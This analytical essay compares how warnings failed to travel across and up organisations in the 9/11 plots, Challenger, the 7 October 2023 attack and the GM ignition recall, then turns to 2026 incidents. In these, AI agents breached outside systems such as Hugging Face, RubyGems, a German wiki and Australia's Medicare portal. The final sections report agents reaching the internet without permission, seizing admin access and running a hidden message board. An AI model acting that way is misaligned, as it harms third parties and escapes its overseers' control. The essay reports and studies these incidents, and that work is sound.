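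The channels also still matter under Dahl's findings. In 2006 a shop employee in New Jersey saw men firing what looked like automatic rifles in a video they had brought in for copying. He told his managers and the police. The police sent the video to state security officials, who sent it to the FBI, which placed two informants in the group. Agents arrested the men in 2007 on charges of plotting to attack the Fort Dix army base. The employee, the police and the state officials each had to pass the tip on before the FBI could collect the precise intelligence that Dahl values.

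How seriously officials took a warning mattered in a case from the summer of 2001. An anonymous letter writer told the FBI's Buffalo office that terrorists had been recruiting young men in nearby Lackawanna, and named eight who had supposedly attended an al Qaeda camp. Specific tips from the public like this one stop most domestic plots. Agents began watching the men as early as June, but the FBI became seriously concerned only after 11 September. The delay did no obvious harm, since the government later found no firm evidence that the men it arrested were planning an attack.

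Dahl argues that the September 11 attacks succeeded because officials had general warning but lacked intelligence specific enough to act on. This is right about the plot as a whole, since no agency knew the date, targets or method. It is less convincing about Mihdhar and Hazmi, whose names and travel the CIA knew. If human sources are as useful as Dahl's figures suggest, better sharing might also have helped the FBI get a specific warning from its informant in California, who knew both men.

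### What hindsight does to the sorting

After every surprise attack, investigators find that some relevant intelligence was already in the system. The Belfer Center brief notes that the intelligence scholar James Wirtz calls this the "first law of intelligence failure". The commission could work backwards from the hijackers to the people who had come across them, so its list of ten opportunities leaves out leads that came to nothing, such as the photographs of FBI offices in New York. A fair estimate of what better sharing would have achieved has to include the time agents would have spent on many such leads.

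Hindsight also affects the labels in the table. Headquarters kept Moussaoui's case from senior officials. If he had turned out to be harmless, few people would call that a vertical failure, and most would probably say the supervisors had done their job by filtering out a weak lead.

Hindsight is less of a problem where officials fell short of a standard that already existed. The CIA had reminded its field offices in December 1999 to watchlist suspected terrorists, so its handling of Mihdhar was a mistake regardless of what he did later. No comparable rule required anyone to check an arrest in Minnesota against the threat reports in Washington. This makes the tenth opportunity, which reveals the most about how the channels worked together, one of the hardest to judge without hindsight.

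## Cases outside 2001: Israel in 2023, Challenger and General Motors

Horizontal and vertical failures were so mixed in 2001 that it is hard to say what fixing only one would have achieved. They are easier to separate in three other disasters. Managers stopped a specific objection from being passed up the night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in 1986. Israeli commanders had Hamas's plan of attack long before 7 October 2023 but did not believe it. At General Motors, people in different departments each knew part of the explanation for a fatal defect. That case also helps show whether companies fail in the same ways as governments.

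### Challenger

Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters, where rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the gap between segments. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, made the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama.

NASA approved launches through four levels, each of which certified to the one above that its part was ready. Contractors were Level IV, and project managers at Marshall were Level III. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program from Houston, was Level II. Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, chaired the final review at Level I. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced how far up these levels the objection went.

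On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. They feared that cold, stiff O-rings would seal the joint too slowly. On the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985, the O-rings had been at about 53°F (12°C), and gas had blown past the first seal and turned the grease behind it jet black. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared sealing the joint with a cold O-ring to shoving a brick, instead of a sponge, into a crack.

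In a teleconference that evening, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. The evidence was incomplete. Gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly could not quantify his concern when asked. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but added that he would not launch over the contractor's objection.

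Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening it had tried unsuccessfully to prove that the motor would fail.

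Two Marshall managers, Stanley Reinartz and Lawrence Mulloy, could have told Aldrich about the dispute. Reinartz's deputy had suggested doing so after an earlier call, and Reinartz acknowledged that he decided against it. The two men telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 that night to tell him that rough seas were keeping the recovery ships away from where the boosters would land, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy later explained that the launch broke no temperature rule and that this was a Level III issue, which Level III had resolved. Moore, Aldrich and Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection.

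This is an especially clear vertical failure, because the channel was open and the people with authority would probably have used the information. Thomas testified that NASA would not have launched below 53°F if he had known, and the Rogers Commission thought a launch "highly unlikely" if the decision-makers had had all the facts. Officials are bound to say such things after losing a crew, so Hardy's remark is better evidence because he made it before the launch. It suggests that even a manager who thought Thiokol was wrong would have treated its objection as decisive if the company had maintained it.

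By the end of the teleconference, though, Thiokol had withdrawn its objection. Aldrich might then have responded to the news as William Lucas, the director of Marshall, did. Reinartz and Mulloy told Lucas about the concern at around 7 p.m. and told him at 5 a.m. that Thiokol and Marshall had resolved it. He knew that some people at Thiokol had first wanted to wait for 53°F, but he had also seen the signed recommendation to launch. He did not object, and he did not tell Moore or Aldrich, because he was outside the launch chain. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight.

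Aldrich therefore needed to hear that the engineers still disagreed, but Thiokol's managers had left this out before NASA's managers had anything to pass on. A rule requiring Reinartz to report every dispute would have helped only if he had reported the dissent as well as the outcome.

NASA's senior managers had also not received a full account of the joint's earlier problems. According to the Rogers Commission, Thiokol did not accept that tests in the late 1970s had revealed a serious flaw in the design, and NASA did not accept its own engineers' judgement that the design was unacceptable. In December 1982 NASA classed the joint as "Criticality 1", meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle and that it had no backup. After one flight in 1985 damaged even a secondary O-ring, Mulloy restricted further launches, then waived the restriction six times in a row. Moore, Aldrich and Thomas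 knew nothing of the restriction or the waivers. Marshall discussed the joint with NASA headquarters that summer, but the discussions bypassed Aldrich's office. Marshall also did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so nobody wrote the reports that would normally have gone to Aldrich.

Challenger also involved a small horizontal failure. On the morning of the launch, a crew inspecting the pad for ice measured about 25°F on the left booster and about 8°F near the bottom of the right one, where the joint failed. The crew did not report the readings because no launch rule covered surface temperatures. Thiokol's engineers had spent the previous day trying to estimate how cold the joints would be.

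### Israel

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Islamist group that governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel and killed about 1,200 people. In November, the New York Times reported that Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's plan for such an attack more than a year before it happened. The roughly 40-page document circulated widely among military and intelligence leaders, who thought the operation was beyond Hamas's abilities. Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, acknowledged in the published summary of its 2025 inquiry that it had received versions of the plan in 2018 and 2022.

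Some junior staff took the danger more seriously. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence unit, warned that Hamas had rehearsed a raid much like the one in the plan. A colonel in the division responsible for Gaza dismissed the scenario as imaginary. Soldiers who watched the border on camera, most of them young women, had also reported unusual training near the fence. Survivors among them said their superiors dismissed the reports.

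According to the army's inquiry, also published in 2025, commanders up to the chief of staff discussed unusual signs from Gaza in the hours before the attack and concluded that no attack was imminent. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has said that nobody woke him.

The cases of the analyst, the observers and the prime minister all fit the description of a vertical failure. But the colonel who rejected the analyst's warning held the same view of Hamas as the leaders above him, so they would probably have rejected it too if he had forwarded it. At NASA, the people who never received the warning would probably have decided differently, so the failure to pass it up mattered more.

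In *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"* (2025), Shmuel Bar, a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, attributes the failure mainly to this shared belief. He compares the attack to the Yom Kippur War of 1973, when Israeli intelligence had ample signs that Egypt and Syria would attack but interpreted them to fit a preconception that they would not. He argues that in 2023 the agencies knew Hamas extremely well, but that this tactical knowledge "did not contribute enough to the strategic analysis." His main evidence is how quickly Israel used its detailed intelligence after the attack. His most striking example, the exploding pagers of 2024, was aimed at Hezbollah in Lebanon, so it is weak evidence of what the agencies knew about Gaza.

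Vertical failure and shared belief can also be hard to separate. Leaders form their beliefs partly from what subordinates send them, so a belief can look unanimous at the top because people lower down have filtered out the evidence against it. If officers at the division had reported every rehearsal and every analyst's dissent for a year, the leaders might have had more reason to question their belief that Hamas could not carry out the attack.

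Sharing information horizontally doesn't necessarily correct a mistaken belief either. Bar writes that in 1973 American intelligence accepted Israel's judgement that the Egyptian and Syrian movements were an exercise and passed it back to Israel, where it seemed to confirm the original error. Israel responded to the 1973 war by assigning analysts to argue the opposite case and encouraging its agencies to challenge one another's assumptions. These measures were not enough in 2023, which fits Betts's doubts about appointing devil's advocates.

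In an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, a writer who spent nearly three decades in American intelligence argues instead that analysts are rarely the bottleneck. He lists the signals about Hamas alongside the President's brief of 6 August 2001 as correct warnings that never led to a decision. This is a reasonable description of the brief, but it fits Israel poorly because intelligence officers there had themselves decided that Hamas's plan was unrealistic.

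### General Motors

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began to recall the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars because the ignition switch turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from a knee could turn the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. GM eventually acknowledged 15 deaths, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2015).

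The company hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His testimony to the Senate, Valukas (2014), in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, and other accounts of his report show how the evidence was divided:

- **The switch engineer**, Raymond DeGiorgio, had approved a switch far below GM's own specification. In 2006 he approved a stronger one but left the part number unchanged.
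- **The engineers who investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005** knew that it stalled. They did not understand that the airbags stopped working when the key moved to "accessory", so they treated stalling as an inconvenience and debated whether a repair was worth the cost.
- **GM's lawyers** began to see claims from crashes in early 2006, according to ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers. One group of lawyers handled safety and another handled lawsuits.
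- **The staff who looked into the airbags** recognised from 2007 that they were failing to inflate in Cobalts, but did not connect this with the switch.

Unlike CIA and FBI staff, these people all worked for one organisation, and no law stopped them from talking to each other. GM also had a committee to catch this kind of problem. Valukas (2014), in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, explains that it included engineers who worked on different parts of the vehicle so that they could recognise whether a fault in one system affected another. On 1 March 2005 the committee heard a presentation on the stalling that offered two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch. As at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, bringing the right specialists together did not ensure that anyone asked the right question.

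GM told its dealers about the stalling that February and suggested that customers take unessential items off their key chains. It did not send the notice to the owners, who were the people at risk, so this was also a horizontal failure.

Outsiders worked out the connection between the switch and the airbags long before GM did. A state trooper's crash report linking the two was in GM's files from 2007, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). GM's investigators could not understand why cars from before the 2008 model year had such different accident records from later ones, because the unchanged part number suggested that the switches were identical. In 2013 an expert working for a family suing GM took two switches apart and found the difference.

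Poor sharing is only part of the explanation. When GM's safety engineers asked DeGiorgio whether he had changed the switch, he told them he had not. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that he later told Valukas's investigators he could not remember key details, including signing the order, but that they concluded "there is no question" he knew he was approving a change. Ordering departments to share information doesn't help much if the person who has it gives a false answer. A new part number would have recorded the change without relying on his memory or honesty.

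The warning was also slow to move up the company. By 2011 GM's outside lawyers had told the company that it might have to pay punitive damages for leaving the problem so long, yet the investigation made little progress for two more years. Even after the expert's discovery, the committee that decided on recalls did not immediately learn about the fatal accidents, and it waited several months, according to MPR News. This was a clear vertical failure, because the committee could order a recall but did not at first know the fact that made one urgent.

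The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* describes some of the habits behind these delays. Employees were reluctant to report problems up the chain or to put safety concerns in writing. They also used the term "GM nod" for meetings in which everybody agreed to a plan, then left and did nothing. The reluctance resembles the silence that researchers found among employees elsewhere, but the nod is closer to a failure to act.

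### What GM's executives knew

Mary Barra, who became GM's chief executive in January 2014, told Congress that employees had kept critical information from senior management. In the record of that hearing, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), members objected that Barra had run product development from 2011 and that the staff responsible for vehicle safety had reported to her directly or through others. They also noted that at least one senior executive working on the switch had reported directly to her, and that two newspapers, one of them The New York Times, had written about the switch in 2005.

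The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, makes a more serious accusation in its *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas re* (2014), arguing that Valukas left out documents showing that the highest levels of management considered stalling a safety defect, and that his report amounted to a defence against criminal charges. An article in Time by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader relays the point that carmakers had issued more than 300 safety recalls for stalling between 1966 and 2013. If senior managers knew that these particular cars were stalling and did nothing, then the warning did reach them and the failure was in not acting on it.

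Valukas interviewed more than 230 witnesses and checked their statements against company documents, but he was working for GM, and his finding that its leaders did not know suited them. His critics' evidence shows that executives should have seen danger in a stalling car, but it does not prove that anyone told them about the Cobalt's airbags. The members of Congress established that the executives could have found out by asking. Bush and Rice were in a similar position when they assumed that the FBI was dealing with the threat at home.

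In a 2015 agreement with prosecutors, GM admitted that from the spring of 2012 until about February 2014 it had failed to tell the federal road safety regulator and the public about the defect, according to a government summary, *General Motors Agrees to Deferred Prosecution Agreement and a $900 Million Forfeiture*. The warning therefore failed to reach an outside authority that could have pressed for a recall, as well as people with authority inside the company.

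The date when GM first knew about the faulty ignition switch is also uncertain. Guarino (2014), in *'Brutally tough' GM report sheds new light faulty ignition switch*, wrote that Valukas's report moved it from 2004 back to 2002. One member of the House committee put it at 2001.

| Case | First knowledge | Highest level reached | Missing link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Late 1970s for the flaw in the joint, 27 January 1986 for the objection to this launch | Reinartz at Level III, and Lucas outside the launch chain | Word to Aldrich and Moore that Thiokol's engineers still objected |
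| Israel | 2018 for the first version of the plan | Military and intelligence leaders for the plan, the chief of staff for the last night's signs | Someone who took the plan seriously and compared it with the rehearsals and the last night's signs |
| General Motors | 2001 or 2002 | Disputed, but top executives say they did not know until the end | The connection between the switch and the airbags |

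### Whether a company has an advantage

As GM's chief executive, Barra had authority over the whole company. By June 2014 she had created a post for a vice president of global vehicle safety, assigned a senior lawyer to speed information across the company, added 35 safety investigators and moved safety decisions to the highest levels of the company. Fifteen people named in Valukas's report had left by then. The 9/11 Commission had to ask the president and Congress for its new director and center, because no official below the president had authority over both the CIA and the FBI.

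A company can therefore remove one cause of horizontal failure, separate chiefs who are each entitled to refuse. But Barra's predecessors had the same power for more than a decade and did not use it on the switch. A chief executive has to learn that the pieces of information exist before ordering people to combine them, so this advantage depends on warnings being passed up. NASA also had a single head, and its written rules required managers to report critical problems to Levels II and I, but Mulloy and Reinartz did not think they had a critical problem.

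Companies also face commercial pressures. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its recommendation, against the views of its engineers, "to accommodate a major customer." Valukas found heavy pressure at GM to keep costs down.

Warnings do work in some companies. The piece in The Cipher Brief is by someone who led a corporate intelligence team before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. He writes that the team predicted the start of the war to within 24 hours and that the company moved its people in time. He is reporting his own success, but cases like this are easy to overlook because they rarely lead to an inquiry.

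These three disasters were chosen because they are well known, so they cannot show how often warnings are not shared or not passed up, in companies or in governments. Investigators examined the files because people had died. Managers may often overrule engineers, or fail to pass on a worrying report, without anything going wrong. For example, Mulloy had waived the restriction on the O-rings for six flights before Challenger's last, and all six returned safely.

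## The view that AI developers mainly fail to tell outsiders and other teams

During 2026 several AI developers found that their models had got into other organisations' computers. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools and little supervision, usually while the companies were training or testing them. The developers' records contained evidence of what the agents had done, but some of the organisations they entered had noticed nothing. On one view, the main failure was therefore horizontal, because developers did not warn the parties at risk and teams inside the companies did not combine what each had seen.

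The view is attractive for the same reason as the case of Mihdhar and Hazmi. To warn a victim, someone only had to write to the right organisation and describe what an agent had done there. No one had to predict a new kind of attack or persuade a sceptical leader. By early October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of such incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review of past tests goes back to November 2025, so some of these notices may have arrived many months late.

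### When developers knew and when they told

The lags below run from the start of each incident, or from the latest possible start where only the month is public.

| Incident | When it happened | Developer knew | Developer told the affected party | Public learned | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | From April | After 21 July | After 21 July | 30 July | At least 91 to the public for the earliest breach, at most 9 of them after Anthropic knew |
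| OpenAI agents attack RubyGems | From 11 May | Unclear | Not before outside researchers did, by their account | 12 May for the attack, 11 September for OpenAI's role | 123 to the public |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | From May | Some weeks before 4 September | Unclear | 4 September | At least 96 to the public |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | 83 to the agency (at most 54 to notice, at least 29 to tell) |
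| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 9 to Hugging Face (9 to trace, none to tell) |

The notice came 83 days after the Medicare breach, which happened early on 19 June in Australia. It was still 18 June in the United States, so counting from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the notice wrongly gives 84 days.

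OpenAI did best with Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, but Hugging Face had already found the attack on its systems. It announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

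The companies made the connection on 20 July, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had left behind, and they contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI system. Each company held evidence that the other needed, and they matched it as soon as they shared it.

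### Not noticing and not telling

A developer cannot tell anyone about an incident it has not noticed, and a better channel to outsiders would not fix that failure of detection. If the developer has noticed the incident and says nothing, the failure is one of disclosure. The total lag does not distinguish between the two, so OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, look more alike in the table than they were.

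Almost all of Anthropic's delay came before it noticed the breaches. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, says the company found the three breaches in a review of its test transcripts. The review covered more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). The State of AI, a news site, adds that Anthropic began the review only after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, and that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions. So for most of the period from April to July, hardly anyone could have passed on a warning.

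The Anthropic case also supports the horizontal view. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic, a competitor, to search its records within days. One of OpenAI's teams had seen agents reaching the internet without permission around 26 May. If OpenAI had told other developers then, Anthropic might have searched eight weeks earlier. However, a report of some odd behaviour in training would have been much less alarming than news of a real attack.

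The German wiki is the clearest case of a developer not telling outsiders what it knew. On 4 September, outside researchers reported that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to the site and turned it into a message board. OpenAI officials had known for weeks, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a Reuters report that NDTV carried as *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*. OpenAI later said it had not disclosed the activity because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*.

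That explanation is partly convincing if all that matters is whether the public would have learned something new. It is less convincing for the people who ran the site. A moderator had been deleting the agents' pages since June, and would have known whom to ask to stop them if told whose agents they were. The day after the researchers published, OpenAI conceded that its disclosure practices "need to expand", as quoted in LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*.

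The attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, is harder to classify. Its security team publicly reported a "major malicious attack" on 12 May. On 11 September researchers attributed it to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI confirmed this, according to The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*. The researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible.

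The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own logs, or it had found the attack and decided not to contact RubyGems. He thought both possibilities were bad. The first seems somewhat more likely to have been an honest failure, because by then OpenAI was searching an enormous number of records. But RubyGems had announced the attack four months earlier, and hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or author field, so OpenAI had a good clue about where to look.

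A company can also choose how thoroughly to investigate. Reuters, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that some OpenAI investigators wanted to examine the wider pattern of agent activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI said it was false that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. If the four people were right, some incidents that look like detection failures resulted partly from such a choice, which a list of dates would not show.

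### The email to Services Australia

The Medicare case has the fullest record because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* is based on them. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending had entered a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. The company emailed the agency at 2.42 am on 10 September, using an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public.

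Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency), and took the portal offline that evening. The responsible minister's advisers heard on 17 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard on 19 September, nine days after the email.

Albanese blamed OpenAI for the delay, saying "It took until September 10 before there was any notification at all" (quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). The dates support him on most of the delay, since OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it told anyone in the government. The government's own systems did not detect the breach, and an OpenAI executive later agreed that the agency might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email.

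The executive, OpenAI's chief strategy officer Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that staff had thought of the breach as a technical situation and so wanted to contact "the technical counterparties", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The email described a "security vulnerability", so a reader could have taken it for another report of a website flaw. The more unusual news was that an AI agent had already used the flaw without anyone telling it to.

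Services Australia then passed on a similarly modest account. It rated the incident "low" in impact, and its written submission to the minister repeated that there was no evidence of access to patient records. On 19 September the minister's office asked whether the agency had involved Australia's AI Safety Institute, the government body set up that year to deal with such risks. The agency's head of information security said it had not, because it had first focused on checking and fixing the problem. So the institute went nine days without a warning that another part of the government had, which was a small horizontal failure by the government itself.

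The public learned of the breach two weeks after the agency did, the last date in the table, but the records show that the company was not solely responsible for that delay. On 18 September a minister's employee asked whether OpenAI might publish, and the agency's security chief said he would ask the company to agree not to publish without mutual consent. A victim can have good reasons to want a weakness fixed before it becomes public. How quickly a developer tells the affected party is therefore a fairer measure of its openness than how quickly it tells the public.

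Telling the victim late is riskier. OpenAI knew of the weakness in the portal by 12 August but did not email the agency until 10 September, and the portal stayed online until 15 September. Anyone else who found the weakness during those 34 days could have used it. OpenAI's review found no sign that its agent had reached patient records or kept its access, so the harm appears to have been small.

### One contractor and several clients

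Anthropic's three breaches happened during tests it ran with the startup Irregular. The two companies had accidentally given the test systems access to the internet, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. Irregular also ran tests in which Meta's and Google's models entered other companies' systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta acknowledged in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

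Anthropic could not have warned Irregular's other clients before late July, because it had not noticed its own breaches. Once it looked, it published its findings within nine days and encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews. A private message could have reached the other clients at most nine days earlier.

Irregular was better placed to help because it worked for several competitors who could not see one another's tests. If it had spotted the open connection in April, it could have checked the systems it ran for its other clients, which might have saved months. But a contractor that handles several companies' unreleased models normally has to keep each client's affairs confidential, and its staff could easily conclude, as the CIA analyst Dave did in New York, that they had no authority to share what they knew.

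Confidentiality need not have prevented a warning about the setup. Irregular could have told its clients to check whether their tests were connected to the internet, without saying whose test had prompted the advice. The 9/11 Commission relied on the same idea when it proposed separating a report's content from its sources. Contracts could require such warnings, but the contractor would still have to notice the problem and be willing to admit a mistake that might lose it business.

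Testers can also report under their own names. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute is a government body, not a commercial contractor, so it had less to lose by publishing.

### Barriers between teams

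Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, has described the company as becoming more siloed. This is one person's impression of a fast-growing company, so it cannot explain the incidents two years after she left, but it suggests that the problem was older than they were.

OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack contains stronger evidence. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents doing much the same thing in a cybersecurity test. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. The leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still did not know about the agents' message board or appreciate why it mattered. The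 attack on Hugging Face began six days later.

Someone who knew about both the May observations and the July outage would have had more reason to suspect that the agents would try again. The report concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. But the leaders could have both recognised the pattern and stopped the tests, so the failure to inform them was partly vertical.

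Sorting incidents into categories seems to have made the barriers worse. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that OpenAI at first treated the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security matter and only later as a case of misalignment, the term for models acting against their developers' intentions. OpenAI says in its own report that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can require people from several specialist teams. The wiki activity did not count as a security incident, and OpenAI had no settled criteria for reporting anything short of one. The CIA had a similar problem when it treated Khalid Sheikh Mohammed mainly as a fugitive.

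OpenAI did tell an outsider quickly when it had a routine for doing so. On 6 July, a day after finding that agents had taken over the internal service, it told JFrog, the maker of the software, about the flaw they had used. Reporting a flaw to the company that can fix it is ordinary practice in the software industry. OpenAI had no comparable routine for telling an organisation that an AI agent had broken into it, and the email to Services Australia reads as though staff had followed the routine for reporting flaws instead.

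OpenAI partly accepts this view, judging by its planned changes. The company says it will specify which teams must join the response to a misalignment incident, and who decides matters such as whether to notify affected parties. It also plans to define which behaviour staff must escalate, so it evidently does not think sharing between teams was the only problem.

### What the developers can say in reply

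Developers can fairly answer that they publish things no intelligence agency would. When they launch a model, they release a system card describing its tests and known risks. OpenAI's report on Hugging Face gives the time of many events to the minute and includes unflattering details, such as that on-call staff advised on 27 June that the test did not need to stop. The company also let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour. All this took about five weeks from the company's first announcement, whereas almost all of the President's Daily Briefs from 2001 are still secret.

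On 16 September OpenAI also published six further cases and a framework for reporting more. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, the company said that no industry-wide standard existed for disclosing misalignment and that it hoped to help create one. The earliest case dated from October 2025, about eleven months before this voluntary disclosure. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months after they happened.

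The comparison with intelligence agencies is too favorable to the companies, because an agency can lose a source by revealing what it knows, while a developer whose agent has entered someone else's system has no similar reason to keep this from the owner. A long public report also does little to help a victim who needed a private message two months earlier. In the Hugging Face, wiki and RubyGems cases, other people revealed the activity before OpenAI acknowledged its part.

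Some observers praised OpenAI's frankness in July, and Hugging Face's chief executive thanked the company for its collaboration. Common Dreams reported that Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Institute, replied that governments could not rely on companies to volunteer useful safety information. His point is hard to dismiss, because outsiders learn of undisclosed cases only when someone else finds them. The researchers who found the wiki were searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents.

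The stronger part of the reply is that investigation takes time. OpenAI said it had spent the weeks between discovering the Medicare breach and reporting it "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It found the breach in a review covering billions of runs. By October it was searching about 50 petabytes of data, which cost more than $500,000 a day, and expected the work to take months, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* and Information Age. If a developer sent a notice about every suspicious entry in those records, the serious ones would be hard to pick out. American officials circulated dubious threats in a similar way after September 2001.

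This justifies some delay in deciding whether anything happened, but not waiting to tell Services Australia until OpenAI could explain everything. Kwon did not defend the wait. He told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first and had learned "that it is better to inform even with partial information." A two-line warning in August that an agent had probably entered the portal would have let the agency start its own checks. If the warning had been wrong, the agency would have spent a few days on unnecessary work.

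OpenAI has since acted faster. Shortly before the October hearing, it alerted the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours. Kwon credited new real-time monitoring of models in training, so OpenAI was faster at least partly because it noticed the breach sooner. The company was also under intense public criticism in Australia by then, so it is hard to know whether it would act as quickly for a little-known victim. Anthropic told the same hearing that it would notify the Australian authorities within days of detecting such an incident, but it had found none there after searching hundreds of millions of transcripts.

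## The view that warnings in AI developers fail on the way up or at the top

Telling outsiders sooner would not help when a developer's staff cannot get a warning past their managers. Critics of the companies say that such warnings never reach the board or chief executive, who then decide without them. They also say that these leaders already know of the danger and carry on. The two claims are easy to confuse because both blame the company's leaders, but leaders cannot have ignored a warning they never received.

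### What OpenAI's board did not hear

In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, though he was back within days. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and one of the directors who voted to remove him, gave her reasons on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had on several occasions given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

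The complaint about safety processes is more serious than the one about ChatGPT's release, because directors with a false picture of those processes could not tell whether a warning would reach them. The release itself was not a warning, and the directors might well have approved it if they had heard about it beforehand.

Toner lost her seat in the dispute, so she has an interest in justifying Altman's dismissal. Bret Taylor, who became chair after Altman's return, replied that an outside law firm had found the dismissal did not stem from concerns about product safety. That finding is about the board's motives and does not establish that Altman had kept the directors properly informed.

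A test of GPT-4 in India is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on Toner's word alone. In 2022 Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, tried an early version of the unreleased model on users of its Bing search engine there. The companies' joint safety board was supposed to review such tests first, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that it had not reviewed this one. Microsoft at first denied that the test involved an OpenAI model, then confirmed that it did and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand.

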